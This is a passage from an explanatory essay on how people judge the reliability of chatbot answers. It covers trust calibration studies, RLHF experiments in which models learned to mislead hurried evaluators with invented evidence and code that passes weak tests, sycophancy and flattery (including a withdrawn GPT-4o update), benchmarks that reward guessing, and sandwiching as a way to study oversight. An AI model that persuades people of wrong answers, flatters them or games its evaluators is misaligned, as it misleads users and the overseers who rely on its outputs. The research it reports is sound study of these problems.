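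For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their prediction. Vafa and colleagues therefore concentrated on pairs likely to produce a change, and trained a small language model, BERT, to predict when people would change their minds. For random pairs, BERT's average predicted probability of a change was 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. In one example, a right answer to a basic question about colour was unlikely to affect what people expected on a complex chemistry question, while a wrong answer was more likely to. Vafa and colleagues warn that this pattern doesn't hold for every pair. But the user in the invented example should reason this way, and the pattern counts against the idea that people simply carry their trust over from easy questions to hard ones.

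People misjudged a model when two questions seemed to need the same ability but the model had only part of it. Llama-2 70B, a model released in 2023, correctly worked out an economic quantity but failed at basic arithmetic. It correctly tracked the players' positions in one football puzzle but failed on an almost identical one. It correctly answered a question about what Hume thought morality was based on but could not say which of two short scenarios described something clearly wrong. In each case, seeing the first answer made people more confident that the model would get the second question right, as a human student usually would have.

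Because of such gaps, a more capable model can give its users a larger share of wrong answers. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic, and another that can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. People who use the first only for arithmetic get only right answers. If they assume that the second can do all mathematics and ask it equally many questions of the three kinds, a third of its answers will be wrong. They will also get right answers on multivariable calculus that the first model couldn't give, so whether they are worse off depends on how much harm an error does.

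To see whether real models differ in this way, Vafa and colleagues scored eight models from 2023 on how well people's expectations fitted their performance. If *b* is the belief that a model will get a question right, the score for that question is

*b* if the model gets it right, and α × (1 − *b*) if it gets it wrong.

α sets how much credit people get for doubting a wrong answer, compared with believing a right one. Someone who weighs errors this way should use the model only if their belief *b* is at least α × (1 − *b*), or equivalently at least α ÷ (1 + α). For α = 1 the threshold is 50%, and for α = 99 it is 99%. Vafa and colleagues rescaled the average scores to lie between 0 and 1. At the 50% threshold, GPT-4 came first with 0.569. At 99% it came last with 0.379, and Alpaca, a much smaller model, came first with 0.392.

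Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence when the stakes are high. The change in ranking is weak evidence for this, since the first- and last-place scores differ by only 0.013. With α = 99, nearly all the weight also falls on questions that a model got wrong, so making fewer errors hardly raises GPT-4's score. The score is roughly people's average doubt about the model's ability to answer those questions. On that reading, people gave GPT-4 an average chance of about 62% of correctly answering the questions it got wrong, which is high for someone who needs to be 99% sure.

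These beliefs were BERT's estimates of what people would think after seeing a single answer, and the survey did not name a particular model. Vafa and colleagues expect that people may generalise differently as they understand language models better. Newer models make fewer mistakes like Llama-2's, but users still have to guess where the remaining ones are.

### After an error

Between December 2024 and January 2025, Ryser and colleagues surveyed 192 people, most of them in Germany and Switzerland, about their experience with ChatGPT and similar systems. Of the 187 who had used them, 68% said they had come across hallucinations, answers that sound plausible but are false. When asked how such errors had affected their trust, 49% said it had not changed, 20% said it had fallen slightly, and 31% said it had fallen a great deal.

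Unchanged trust may be reasonable. Someone who already expects one answer in ten to be wrong learns little from seeing a wrong one, and one participant said they had been very sceptical from the start. Another had assumed "almost naively" that the chatbot would probably answer everything correctly, and so had good reason to lose trust. A few participants hadn't known about hallucinations and probably lost trust during the survey, which showed them an example. One wrote that "now every answer AI has ever given me makes me feel insecure", though a single example shows only that errors happen, not how often. Ryser and colleagues did not measure how accurate the answers were, so their survey can't establish whose trust ended up matching that accuracy best.

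Users learn only from the errors they notice. Among users who had encountered hallucinations, 58% named poor content as the main sign, and a few mentioned intuition or common sense. One had found answers that were "inconsistent or simply wrong". Inconsistency is a useful cue because contradictory statements can't both be true. Users will usually miss a wrong answer that is consistent and agrees with what they already believe. If 20 of the last 200 answers a user received were wrong and she noticed 5, she will estimate the error rate at 2.5% instead of 10%. She will also have noticed most of those 5 in subjects she knows well, so she may conclude that the chatbot is unreliable only in those subjects.

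About one in nine users said they adjusted their trust to the situation. One user's trust was 100% if a mistake would be acceptable and 70% to 80% if the answer had to be correct. Taken literally, this confuses trust with reliance, because an answer doesn't become less likely to be right when more depends on it. The adjustment would make sense if important questions were harder, or if this user only meant they would check the important answers.

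### Distrust of correct answers

Some people trust a system less than its abilities justify, which Ryser and colleagues call undertrust. Many of the Aalborg participants checked the chatbot against Google's top search result, and often trusted Google more even when both gave the same answer. They may have had good reason to think Google more reliable in general, but once they saw that the two answers matched, they should have been equally confident in both, since both made the same claim.

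The Radboud result may also reflect undertrust. If users rate a curt, correct system no higher than an eloquent, incorrect one, some of them are probably passing over good answers because of how they are written. In Ryser and colleagues' survey, one participant who never used language models explained, "I don't trust the quality". Such a person seldom finds out whether that distrust is justified, because she never sees the correct answers she would have received.

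The harm from undertrust depends on what people do instead. Suppose a user notices a chatbot make one silly mistake and ignores it from then on, though it would have answered 95 of her next 100 questions about common medicines correctly. If she asks a pharmacist, she loses some time but probably gets better advice. If she guesses and gets 60 right, she ends up with 40 wrong answers instead of 5.

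## How training affects how convincing wrong answers are

A chatbot's fluent, confident manner comes partly from its training. A language model first learns to predict the next word in a vast amount of text, which makes it good at continuing text but not necessarily at answering questions helpfully. Developers therefore train it further, often by *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). Human raters compare two answers to the same question and choose the better one. A separate model, the reward model, learns from many of these choices to predict which answers raters will prefer, and scores new answers accordingly. The developer then gradually adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher.

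The reward model's score measures what raters prefer, and they can favour right answers only if they recognise them. Suppose raters compare a confident, wrong answer about a blood thinner with a hedged, right one. They choose the right answer whenever they can check, but choose the confident one 70% of the time when they can't. If they can check one comparison in five, they choose the wrong answer in 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% of comparisons, and the reward model learns to score it higher. Raters choose the right answer in most comparisons only if they can check more than about 29% of them.

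### An experiment with hurried evaluators

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether such training makes wrong answers more convincing. They used two tasks with an answer key. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a program, which counted as correct only if it passed all of its tests, 34 on average.

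Wen and colleagues used two small models, Llama-2-7B for reading and DeepSeek-Coder-7B for programming. For the reading task, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of answers to similar questions and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. They had too few human judgements to train a reward model for programming. In a pilot study, evaluators wrote only two or three simple tests for each program, so the researchers rewarded the model whenever its program passed the two easiest tests.

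Human evaluators then judged answers to 250 questions per task, without knowing whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF. On the reading task, 35 experienced readers had three minutes per answer and could see the passage. On the programming task, ten students who knew Python had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own test cases.

RLHF barely improved the models' accuracy, but evaluators accepted more of their answers and made more mistakes in judging them, as the table shows. The wrong-acceptance rate in the last row covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, so a different mix of questions can't explain the change.

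| | Reading, rewarded by judgements of similar answers | Reading, rewarded by Chatbot Arena votes | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in share of answers accepted | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate, before and after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong-acceptance rate, before and after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

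The readers had become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. A greater readiness to accept any answer would not explain the rise in their overall error rate. About half of the answers in the reading task were right, so readers would have gained on right answers roughly what they lost on wrong ones. In one version they were wrong 58.5% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from tossing a coin.

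Evaluators put in at least as much effort after RLHF as before. The readers used their full three minutes in both cases, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests. Depending on the version, between 71% and 90% of evaluators made more errors after RLHF, so the rise did not come from a few gullible people.

Before RLHF, arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or cited something irrelevant. Afterwards the arguments were more consistent, and their invented evidence looked more relevant. One argument quoted made-up economic statistics, which an evaluator gave as a reason for agreeing. The programs also became harder to read, so evaluators had to rely on tests they wrote themselves. One program passed all four of an evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the full set.

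### Faults in the training

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, argue that faults in the training probably caused much of this effect. They found that the software had cut each passage to fewer than 500 tokens. When they had GPT-4o assess the shortened passages, it rated 86% to 88% of cases as having too little text left to determine the right answer. The reward models did not receive the passage at all, so their scores could reflect how good an argument sounded but not whether it was true. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training, the model ended up choosing the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

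They then repeated the Chatbot Arena version with a newer language model (Llama 3.1), added step-by-step reasoning, and gave the full passage to both the language model and the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%. To see whether the newer model explained the difference, they kept it but shortened the passages again and hid them from the reward model. Accuracy then stayed close to chance, so the passages had mattered a great deal. But accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, which suggests that the original result also depended on other details.

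The programming task had milder faults. The software cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have favoured dense, unreadable code. Chandna and colleagues say they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect on programming.

In a version of the critique called *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues reply that popular training software commonly shortens long inputs and that many companies lack the computing power to avoid this. They withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long text. Chandna and colleagues object that the original paper mentioned neither the shortening nor the withheld passage and presented its training as standard.

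Evaluators did accept more of the trained models' wrong answers, but the critique casts doubt on whether ordinary RLHF produces such models. In the reading task, the model usually lacked the information it needed to be right, so it could raise its score only by being more persuasive. A chatbot often has some relevant information, and a right answer may be easier to defend than a wrong one. The experiment is therefore most relevant to questions that neither the model nor the rater can answer. Chandna and colleagues retested only one of the three versions and did not repeat the human evaluation, so they have not shown that people would reject the repaired model's wrong answers.

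### Preferences for confidence and agreement

Raters' preferences may also make wrong answers more convincing. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) states that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, so a model can get a higher reward for a plausible invention than for admitting ignorance. Wen and colleagues write that people tend to approve flawed answers that are assertive or long-winded. Both papers cite earlier work for these claims. If the claims are right, RLHF removes hedges that users might have taken as a warning.

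*Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) describes more direct evidence that raters like agreement. Sharma and colleagues analysed preference data released by Anthropic, the developer of Claude, and found that raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs. Training a model to satisfy such preferences sometimes made it less truthful. Researchers call a model's tendency to agree with users *sycophancy*, and it makes the model's agreement weaker evidence that the user is right. If the patient writes that she thinks the painkiller is safe and the chatbot agrees, she has learnt less than if she had asked without giving her opinion.

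*Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared a model before and after RLHF. After training, more than 80% of its answers received the top rating, a 48% increase according to the paper. In a marketplace scenario, the trained model also used more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and true statements chosen to mislead, so the top ratings did not show that its answers had become more honest. The comparison did not measure how many users would have believed a false claim.

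Feedback from ordinary users may be a worse guide for training than feedback from paid raters. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on user feedback has already led models in public use to mislead people, and they distinguish this from the paid-rater feedback that Wen and colleagues had in mind. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become excessively flattering.

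### Tests that reward guessing

Even without raters, a language model can produce wrong answers that look right. For *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. A model can learn how people write dates from its training text because they follow a pattern, but no pattern links a person to a birthday, so it can learn each birthday only from texts that mention it. Kalai and colleagues show mathematically that, under simplified conditions, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after this first stage of training. This would happen even if the training text contained no errors.

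Later training could teach the model to answer "I don't know" instead of guessing. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this, because they give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose two models can each reliably answer the same 60 of 100 questions. One answers "I don't know" to the other 40 and scores 60. The other guesses, gets 10 of the 40 right and scores 70. A developer who goes by the score will prefer the second model, but a user who accepts all its answers will accept 30 wrong ones.

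Deducting one point for each wrong answer would reverse the ranking in the example, because the cautious model would still score 60 but the guessing model would fall to 40. More generally, if each wrong answer loses *L* points and "I don't know" scores nothing, answering raises a model's expected score only if its chance of being right is above *L* ÷ (1 + *L*), the same threshold as in Vafa and colleagues' score. With a three-point penalty, the threshold is 75%.

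The later journal version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), compares two OpenAI models, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy, but it answered almost every question and got more than three quarters of them wrong. GPT-5-mini often declined to answer and made far fewer errors. When Kalai and colleagues stated the scoring rules in the questions, GPT-5-mini scored higher.

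The researchers also tested a simple way to reduce errors in four leading models of the time: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered a question twice and declined to answer if it judged the two answers inconsistent. All four gave fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones, so a developer's models would score lower on ordinary accuracy tests if it adopted the method.

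This argument better explains why models guess than why they sound sure. If the grader accepted "Probably 30 September", that answer could earn the same point as "30 September" and would give the user some warning. The argument also depends on how much developers care about these scores. Kalai and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, write that developers use the scores throughout development, including when they choose training data and methods.

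### Training for warmth

An Oxford experiment shows that training a chatbot to change its style can also affect its accuracy. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) took 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite them in a warmer tone without changing their content. They trained five models to imitate the rewritten replies, then asked the original and warmer versions of each model the same factual questions.

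The warm models made more errors on all four tests. The increase was 8.6 percentage points on medical exam questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase was 7.4 points after adjusting for differences between models and tests. The paper's summary gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which is higher than the average for any of these tests and presumably describes particular models and conditions.

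The gap was wider when users seemed to need comfort. Warm models made 11.9 points more errors than the originals when the user expressed sadness along with the question, and 11 points more when the user stated a false belief. The patient with the headache might well do both, by saying that she is miserable and that she thinks one tablet will be fine.

To check whether any further training would have had this effect, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. These models did about as well as the originals or better. On standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, the warm models did about as well as before, except that the smallest did worse on general knowledge. A developer who ran only those tests could have missed the problem. Instructing a model to be warm, rather than training it, had a weaker and less consistent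 effect.

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that models may learn from human writing that warmth and agreement go together, because people often soften the truth to be kind, or that raters may have rewarded warmth more than correctness. They caution that commercial developers may use more sophisticated training, and that real users may seldom combine a factual question with a personal disclosure. They measured how often models were wrong but did not test whether people believed the wrong answers. Liao and Sundar found that people trusted a chatty assistant more. A friendly chatbot might therefore make more mistakes, and users might accept more of them, but neither experiment measured both effects.

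### Rewarding correct answers and honest doubt

If developers have an answer key, they can reward correct answers directly instead of using raters. Wen and colleagues tried this on their two tasks. Accuracy rose, and the wrong-acceptance rate rose much less than it had with RLHF. In the reading task, however, they rewarded only the model's choice, not its argument. The arguments were mostly unconvincing, and evaluators often said they were unsure. Users may therefore reject right answers from a model trained this way because it hasn't learned to explain them.

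Rewarding only correct answers still encourages guessing. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) adds a reward for "I don't know". If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one 0 and "I don't know" 0.3, a model does best by answering only when its chance of being right is above 30%. In tests on several models, a moderate version of this reward could significantly reduce wrong answers without severely reducing performance, particularly in larger models. The developer still has to choose the size of the reward, and too large a reward would teach the model to withhold useful answers.

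Incentives also affect how sure people claim to be. Wen and colleagues paid their programmers $2 for saying they were unsure. Judgements made with full confidence earned $9 if correct and $1 if incorrect, so someone with no idea whether a program worked would earn $5 on average by claiming to be certain. Wen and colleagues chose these payments to discourage evaluators from answering "unsure", and they warn against reading the stated confidence as a probability. The payments were the same before and after RLHF, so they don't explain the rise in errors.

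A better rule rewards accurate confidence. Suppose a model states a probability *q* that its answer is right, and earns

1 − (*q* − *y*)²,

where *y* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the model's real chance is 60%, it earns 0.76 on average by saying 60% and only 0.64 by saying 95%. It earns more if it can also tell its good answers from its bad ones. The chatbot described earlier, which was 95% sure of half its answers and 25% sure of the rest, would earn 0.88 on average.

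All these rewards need an answer key during training. Developers have one for exam questions and for programs they can test, but not for much of what people ask chatbots. A model that has learned to admit doubt about mathematics may not do so about medicines, so researchers would have to test that separately.

### What developers say they want

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for how models should behave. OpenAI's summary of an earlier update to the Spec lists factual accuracy among the basic standards and describes the default style as "warm, empathetic, and helpful". Kalai and colleagues report that OpenAI ranks a correct answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one. They call this ranking vague, and it doesn't specify how sure a model should be before it answers. Anthropic also wants warmth. Ibrahim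 and colleagues cite a 2024 text in which the company describes a "warm relationship" with users.

The Oxford experiment suggests that accuracy and warmth may be hard to achieve together, though Ibrahim and colleagues used their own training rather than OpenAI's or Anthropic's. The flattering version of GPT-4o shows that a developer can release a model and then judge its behaviour unacceptable. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a post about Kalai and colleagues' work, says that GPT-5 makes things up significantly less, especially when it reasons before answering, but still does so sometimes. The SimpleQA results fit OpenAI's ranking better for GPT-5-mini, which often declined to answer, than for o4-mini, which almost never did. OpenAI made both models, so a user who knew only the company's stated aims could not have told which was more likely to guess.

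## Experiments in which the researcher has the answer key and the user does not

A model that often guesses does little harm if its users can spot the guesses. To test whether they can, a researcher must know which answers are right, and the participants must have no practical way to find out. These conditions are hard to meet together, because participants can often look up the answer to a question that experts have settled.

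### Keeping the answer from participants

The most direct solution is to ask people about subjects they have never studied. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, recruited 192 people online and asked them about contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an artificial language. Each question had two options. Before getting any help, participants chose the right one 55% of the time, so most were close to guessing. This method lets the researcher control how hard the questions are, but a few participants may still know the subject.

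The answer key can also be wrong, and this matters more as models improve. Say a model answers 950 of 1,000 questions correctly, but the key has the wrong answer for 30 of those 950. The researcher will count 80 errors, although 30 of them are correct answers, and will conclude that users who accepted those 30 answers were misled.

Another solution is to hide the text that contains the answer. The model gets a whole story or report, and participants get only a summary, or a few minutes with the full text. The researcher then knows what participants lack, and can let other people read everything to see how well they do when they can check. Participants may still guess from general knowledge, since some options are implausible even to someone who hasn't read the story. Participants who get five minutes with the full text can also do some checking, by asking the model for a quotation and searching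 for it, so the experiment partly tests how well people check.

Researchers can also write the answers themselves and plant errors in them. This gives them the most control, because they can show two groups answers that differ in only one fact. If one group accepts its answer more often, length and tone can't explain the difference. But planted errors may be easier or harder to notice than a model's own. An edited sentence can contradict the rest of the answer, whereas a model that gets a fact wrong may build a consistent argument on it.

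To get more realistic errors, a researcher can ask a model many questions and select some that it gets wrong, so that the wrong answers have the model's own style and reasoning. Recchia and colleagues gave each participant four questions, chosen so that the model answered exactly three correctly when the researchers asked it directly. However, the model may have failed on the questions it got wrong because they were obscure or badly worded, and participants might then distrust its answers just because the questions look odd.

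When the question is about the future, even the researcher has no answer key until later, so participants can't look up the answer. They see a model's forecast of next month's inflation, for example, and state how strongly they believe it, and the researcher scores them when the official figure comes out. Luck has a large effect on these scores. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and it happens. Under the scoring rule 1 − (*q* − *y*)², where *q* is the stated probability and *y* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, someone who was certain of it earns 1 point and someone who said 70% earns 0.91. Over many such events, certainty earns 0.70 on average and the accurate forecast earns 0.79. The researcher therefore needs many forecasts to find out who judges well, and they should concern separate events, because ten forecasts about one election can all be wrong together.

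### Sandwiching

Some researchers want to know whether people can get reliable answers from a model when they can't check them. In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, Ajeya Cotra (2021) gave the example of health advice. She thought GPT-3, a leading model at the time, had absorbed enough medical knowledge to give better advice than strangers on Reddit, but tended to imitate a random internet user instead. She proposed "sandwiching" such a model between people who know less than it does about a task and people who know more. The non-experts work with the model and try to match the experts' judgement. In the discussion under her post, Cotra agreed that the experts should contribute nothing to the model's training, not even data. She wanted researchers to practise for a time when models know more than any expert and nobody can catch their mistakes.

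Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) carried out a simplified version in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. In the full design, non-experts keep adjusting a model until they are satisfied with it, and experts then judge the result. In the simplified version, participants could chat with a model but not retrain it, and existing answer keys replaced the experts. Five people answered exam questions from MMLU, a collection that ranges from school to professional level. Another five answered questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words, with five minutes per question. Each person answered 100 four-option questions with the model's help and then 100 others without it.

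| Share of right answers | Exam questions | Timed story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best method tried | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People working with the model did much better than people alone or the model alone. The scores in the table come from only four people per task, because Bowman and colleagues left out one person from each group who had beaten the model unaided, with a score of 84% or 89%, and so didn't count as a non-expert. Leaving them out was reasonable, but it made it harder to see cases where the model failed to help. Unlike the patient with the headache, participants saw the right answer after each question, so they could find out which ways of questioning the model worked.

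Participants' average confidence on the exam questions rose from 54% without the model to 80% with it, so they went from slightly too cautious to slightly too sure. Bowman and colleagues also combined the four participants' answers into a vote weighted by confidence. The vote reached its maximum confidence of 99% on 84 exam questions, but only 81% of those answers were right. The calculation multiplied the four participants' probabilities as if their judgments were independent, but they had all consulted the same model and could share its mistakes.

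Recchia and colleagues later reanalysed these data. On the exam questions, people who had more than one exchange with the model were less likely to be right. Harder questions may have led to longer conversations, but Recchia and colleagues suggest that part of the gain came from people answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answers to the rest.

A rough calculation shows how well that policy could work. If participants knew some exam answers for certain and guessed the rest, a score of 57.2% means that they knew about 43%. If they had then accepted the model's answer to every other question, and it was right on 57.2% of those, they would have scored 75.6%, close to their actual score of 75.4%. The match may be a coincidence, since conversations averaged about 11 turns and knowledge is seldom all or nothing. On the story questions, the same calculation gives 72%, less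 than the 76.8% they scored, perhaps because they could look for evidence in the text. Still, people can score higher than a model by adding what they know, even if they can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

The participants in Recchia and colleagues' experiment had little knowledge of their own to add. After talking to GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, they were right 71% of the time, while the model's direct answers were right 75% of the time. Someone who accepted every direct answer would therefore have done better than the average participant.

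In a second experiment, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions. For each one, they read a fixed answer from GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time, and then researched online for about 20 minutes. Those who also received GPT-4's suggestions of what to look up were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those who didn't. Ten other people, who had the web but no AI answer, were also right 73% of the time. Two of those ten scored higher than all 106 people in the main experiment, and two scored lower than nearly all of them, so this small group mainly shows how much people's research skills differ.

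The 2022 result therefore depended on who took part and what they knew. It is harder to repeat with newer models, because there are fewer questions on which an untrained person can contribute. Researchers still use sandwiching for tasks without a single right option. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), a non-expert describes the software they want and a model drafts a requirements document. The measure of success is how close non-expert supervision comes to expert supervision.

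### Answering before and after the advice

Many experiments on advice use the judge-advisor procedure, which dates to at least 1995. A participant, the judge, answers a question alone, sees the advice and answers again. In a one-step experiment, the participant sees the question and the advice together and answers once. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used two or more steps and four used one, with some studies counted in both groups.

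The participant's first answer, given before the advice, separates people who took right advice from those who already had the right answer, which helps researchers see what the advice changed. The first answer, the advice and the final answer can each be right or wrong, which gives eight patterns. The four in the table are the most informative, because in each of them either the first answer or the advice is right, but not both.

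| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Usual reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | The advice corrected the participant |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | The participant passed over good advice |
| Right | Wrong | Right | The participant held out against bad advice |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | The advice misled the participant |

These readings assume that the first answer expresses a belief, but it may be a guess if the question is too hard for the participant. If 100 people who know nothing about a two-option question answer it, about 50 will guess right. If all 100 then see wrong advice and follow it, the researcher will record that the advice misled about 50 people and changed nothing for the rest, although all 100 followed it for the same reason.

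Asking how sure people are of their first answer reduces this problem. In Recchia and colleagues' first experiment, participants who said they were not just guessing were right 60% of the time. Even those answers reflected little knowledge, so a researcher shouldn't assume that a participant who gave one up had known it was right.

Asking for a first answer can also change how people treat the advice. They may defend an answer once they have given it, or notice an error in the advice because they have already thought about the question. Bowman and colleagues cite earlier research in which teams of people and AI systems did worse when people saw the system's answer and its reasons before trying the problem themselves. The patient asked the chatbot because she had no answer, so a one-step experiment is closer to her situation. But it needs a comparison group that gets no advice, and it shows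 only the average effect of the advice, not whose answers changed. Randomly assigning people to one step or two would show whether giving a first answer made a difference.

### What can distort the results

Researchers often decide how frequently the advice is wrong, and this determines which policy works best for participants. Some experiments on debate, in which two models argue for opposite answers, compare it with a single adviser that argues for the right answer only half the time. A participant who always agrees with that adviser scores 50%, the same as guessing. Recchia and colleagues made the advice right 75% of the time, and always agreeing with it would have scored higher than the average participant did. If a chatbot is right 95% of the time, hardly anyone could do better than by always agreeing with it on questions they can't check.

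Raising the error rate gives researchers more wrong answers to study. At a rate of 5%, a participant who is shown 20 answers will see only one wrong answer on average. But participants who notice many errors may become warier than they would be outside the experiment. The share of accepted answers that are wrong will also be higher than in ordinary use, even if people judge each answer in the same way.

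Holding the accuracy of advice constant can also make a sensible rule, such as trusting advice more when two assessments agree, look like a mistake. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, by Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), 240 people judged used-car prices with the help of an AI system that combined an assessment of the car's photos with an assessment of its specifications. The combined advice was right 75% of the time, whether or not the two assessments agreed. Seeing that the assessments agreed made people follow the advice more often, while seeing that they disagreed made no difference.

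In earlier studies, disagreement tended to go with poorer advice, so researchers could not separate their effects. Mishra and colleagues separated them by holding accuracy constant. Outside the experiment, however, agreement is often some evidence that an answer is right, so participants who gave weight to it may have been using a rule that normally works but that the experiment had made useless.

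Participants in online experiments can easily look up answers. In their first experiment, Recchia and colleagues asked people not to use Google or any other outside service, but at least one did. In the second, they allowed web searches but banned chatbots, and had participants record their screens. They had also reworded existing questions so that searching for the exact text would not find the answer. The rules allowed substitutes, however, and at least one participant passed the work to somebody else.

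Payment affects how much effort people put in. Bowman and colleagues paid participants at least $20 an hour but nothing extra for right answers, though the researchers reported that participants worked hard. In Recchia and colleagues' second experiment, the first 67 people received a flat fee per question, and those with research suggestions did slightly worse than those without. The other 39 could also earn $15 for each right answer, and among them the difference disappeared. This doesn't prove that the bonus helped, because the researchers also changed the instructions and the later group was small.

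A bonus for right answers also gives participants different stakes from the patient's. Someone who earns $15 for a right answer and loses nothing for a wrong one should choose the more likely option even if its chance of being right is only 51%. The patient would want much better odds before taking the painkiller. A researcher could imitate her stakes by paying $1 for accepting a right answer, deducting $19 for accepting a wrong one and paying nothing for declining. Accepting then earns money on average only if the answer has more than a 95% chance of being right.

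Live models bring a different problem, because they may not repeat the errors that led the researcher to choose the questions. In Recchia and colleagues' first experiment, each participant had one question that the model had got wrong when the researchers asked it directly. In 72 of these 192 cases, the participant still reached the right answer. In 20 of the 72, the live model had argued for the right answer throughout, so the participant had no error to detect. In another 40, participants had got the model to contradict itself, pieced the answer together from its replies, or both. A fixed reply would have removed the 20 false successes, but it would also have prevented the follow-up questions that helped in the 40.

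Raees and Papangelis found that seven of the 22 studies simulated the AI with a scripted system. Most of the others used systems that classify cases such as loan applications or pictures of birds, and a person can only accept or reject the result. But a chatbot's reply may contain one wrong sentence among nine right ones, and a user may accept only part of it.

Instructions can reveal what the researchers are looking for. In their first experiment, Recchia and colleagues told participants that the assistant was usually right but sometimes made things up, suggested ways to cross-examine it, and tested whether they had understood. Without this kind of information, participants would have had no basis for deciding how much to trust the assistant. But people seldom get such instructions just before using a chatbot at home, so the experiment shows what people do when they are on their guard. To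 study ordinary behaviour, a researcher could have participants write a note of advice to a friend with the chatbot's help, and count the false claims they pass on. The researcher would have to tell them afterwards which claims were false.

A large number of answers can also hide a small number of people. If each person gives *m* answers, and any two answers by the same person have a correlation of *r*, then *n* answers carry about as much information as

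*n* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)

independent ones. With *r* at 0.1, 2,000 answers from 100 people are worth about 690. The 400 answers that four people gave with the model's help in each of Bowman and colleagues' tasks would be worth about 37.

An experiment needs enough questions as well as enough participants, because one persuasive wrong answer can mislead everybody who sees it. In Recchia and colleagues' second experiment, results varied far more between questions than between participants, so recruiting more people would not have made up for having too few questions. Researchers can use a statistical model that accounts for differences between people and between questions. If they only need to compare groups of people, they can give each participant an average score, as Recchia and colleagues did in their main analysis of that experiment.

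The choice of participants also limits what we can conclude from the results. In 20 of the 22 studies in the review, participants were novices, mostly people doing paid tasks online. Raees and Papangelis consider this a weakness because such people may have no expertise or personal interest in the decision. Researchers studying uncheckable answers need participants who lack expertise, but the lack of personal interest is still a problem, because a wrong answer about someone else's medicine has little effect on them.

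### A sound study

A study of questions like the patient's could avoid most of these problems by following these steps.

1. Two pharmacists separately answer a large set of questions about medicines. The researcher keeps the questions on which they agree.
2. A current chatbot answers those questions. The researcher saves its replies, records the version and assembles two sets of replies, one 90% right and the other 60% right, on questions of similar difficulty.
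3. Several hundred adults without medical training each judge 20 replies from one of the sets. They learn beforehand how often replies in their set are right, so the researcher can tell how much trust they have reason to give. Another group answers the questions without seeing any replies, which shows how much people already know.
4. Half of the people who see replies first give an answer of their own and say how sure they are of it. The other half see the reply at once.
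5. Everyone states the probability that the reply is right, and then accepts it, declines it or pays a small fee to check it. Accepting a wrong reply costs them more than accepting a right one earns.
6. The researcher publishes the plan for the analysis before collecting any data, and allows for differences between people and between questions. Afterwards, she tells participants which replies were wrong.

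## Counting right and wrong answers accepted

The researcher can sort participants' judgements into four groups, by whether the answer was right or wrong and whether the participant accepted or rejected it. Most measures of reliance are ratios of the counts in these groups. Two such ratios can lead to opposite conclusions, as they do in a recent experiment on explanations.

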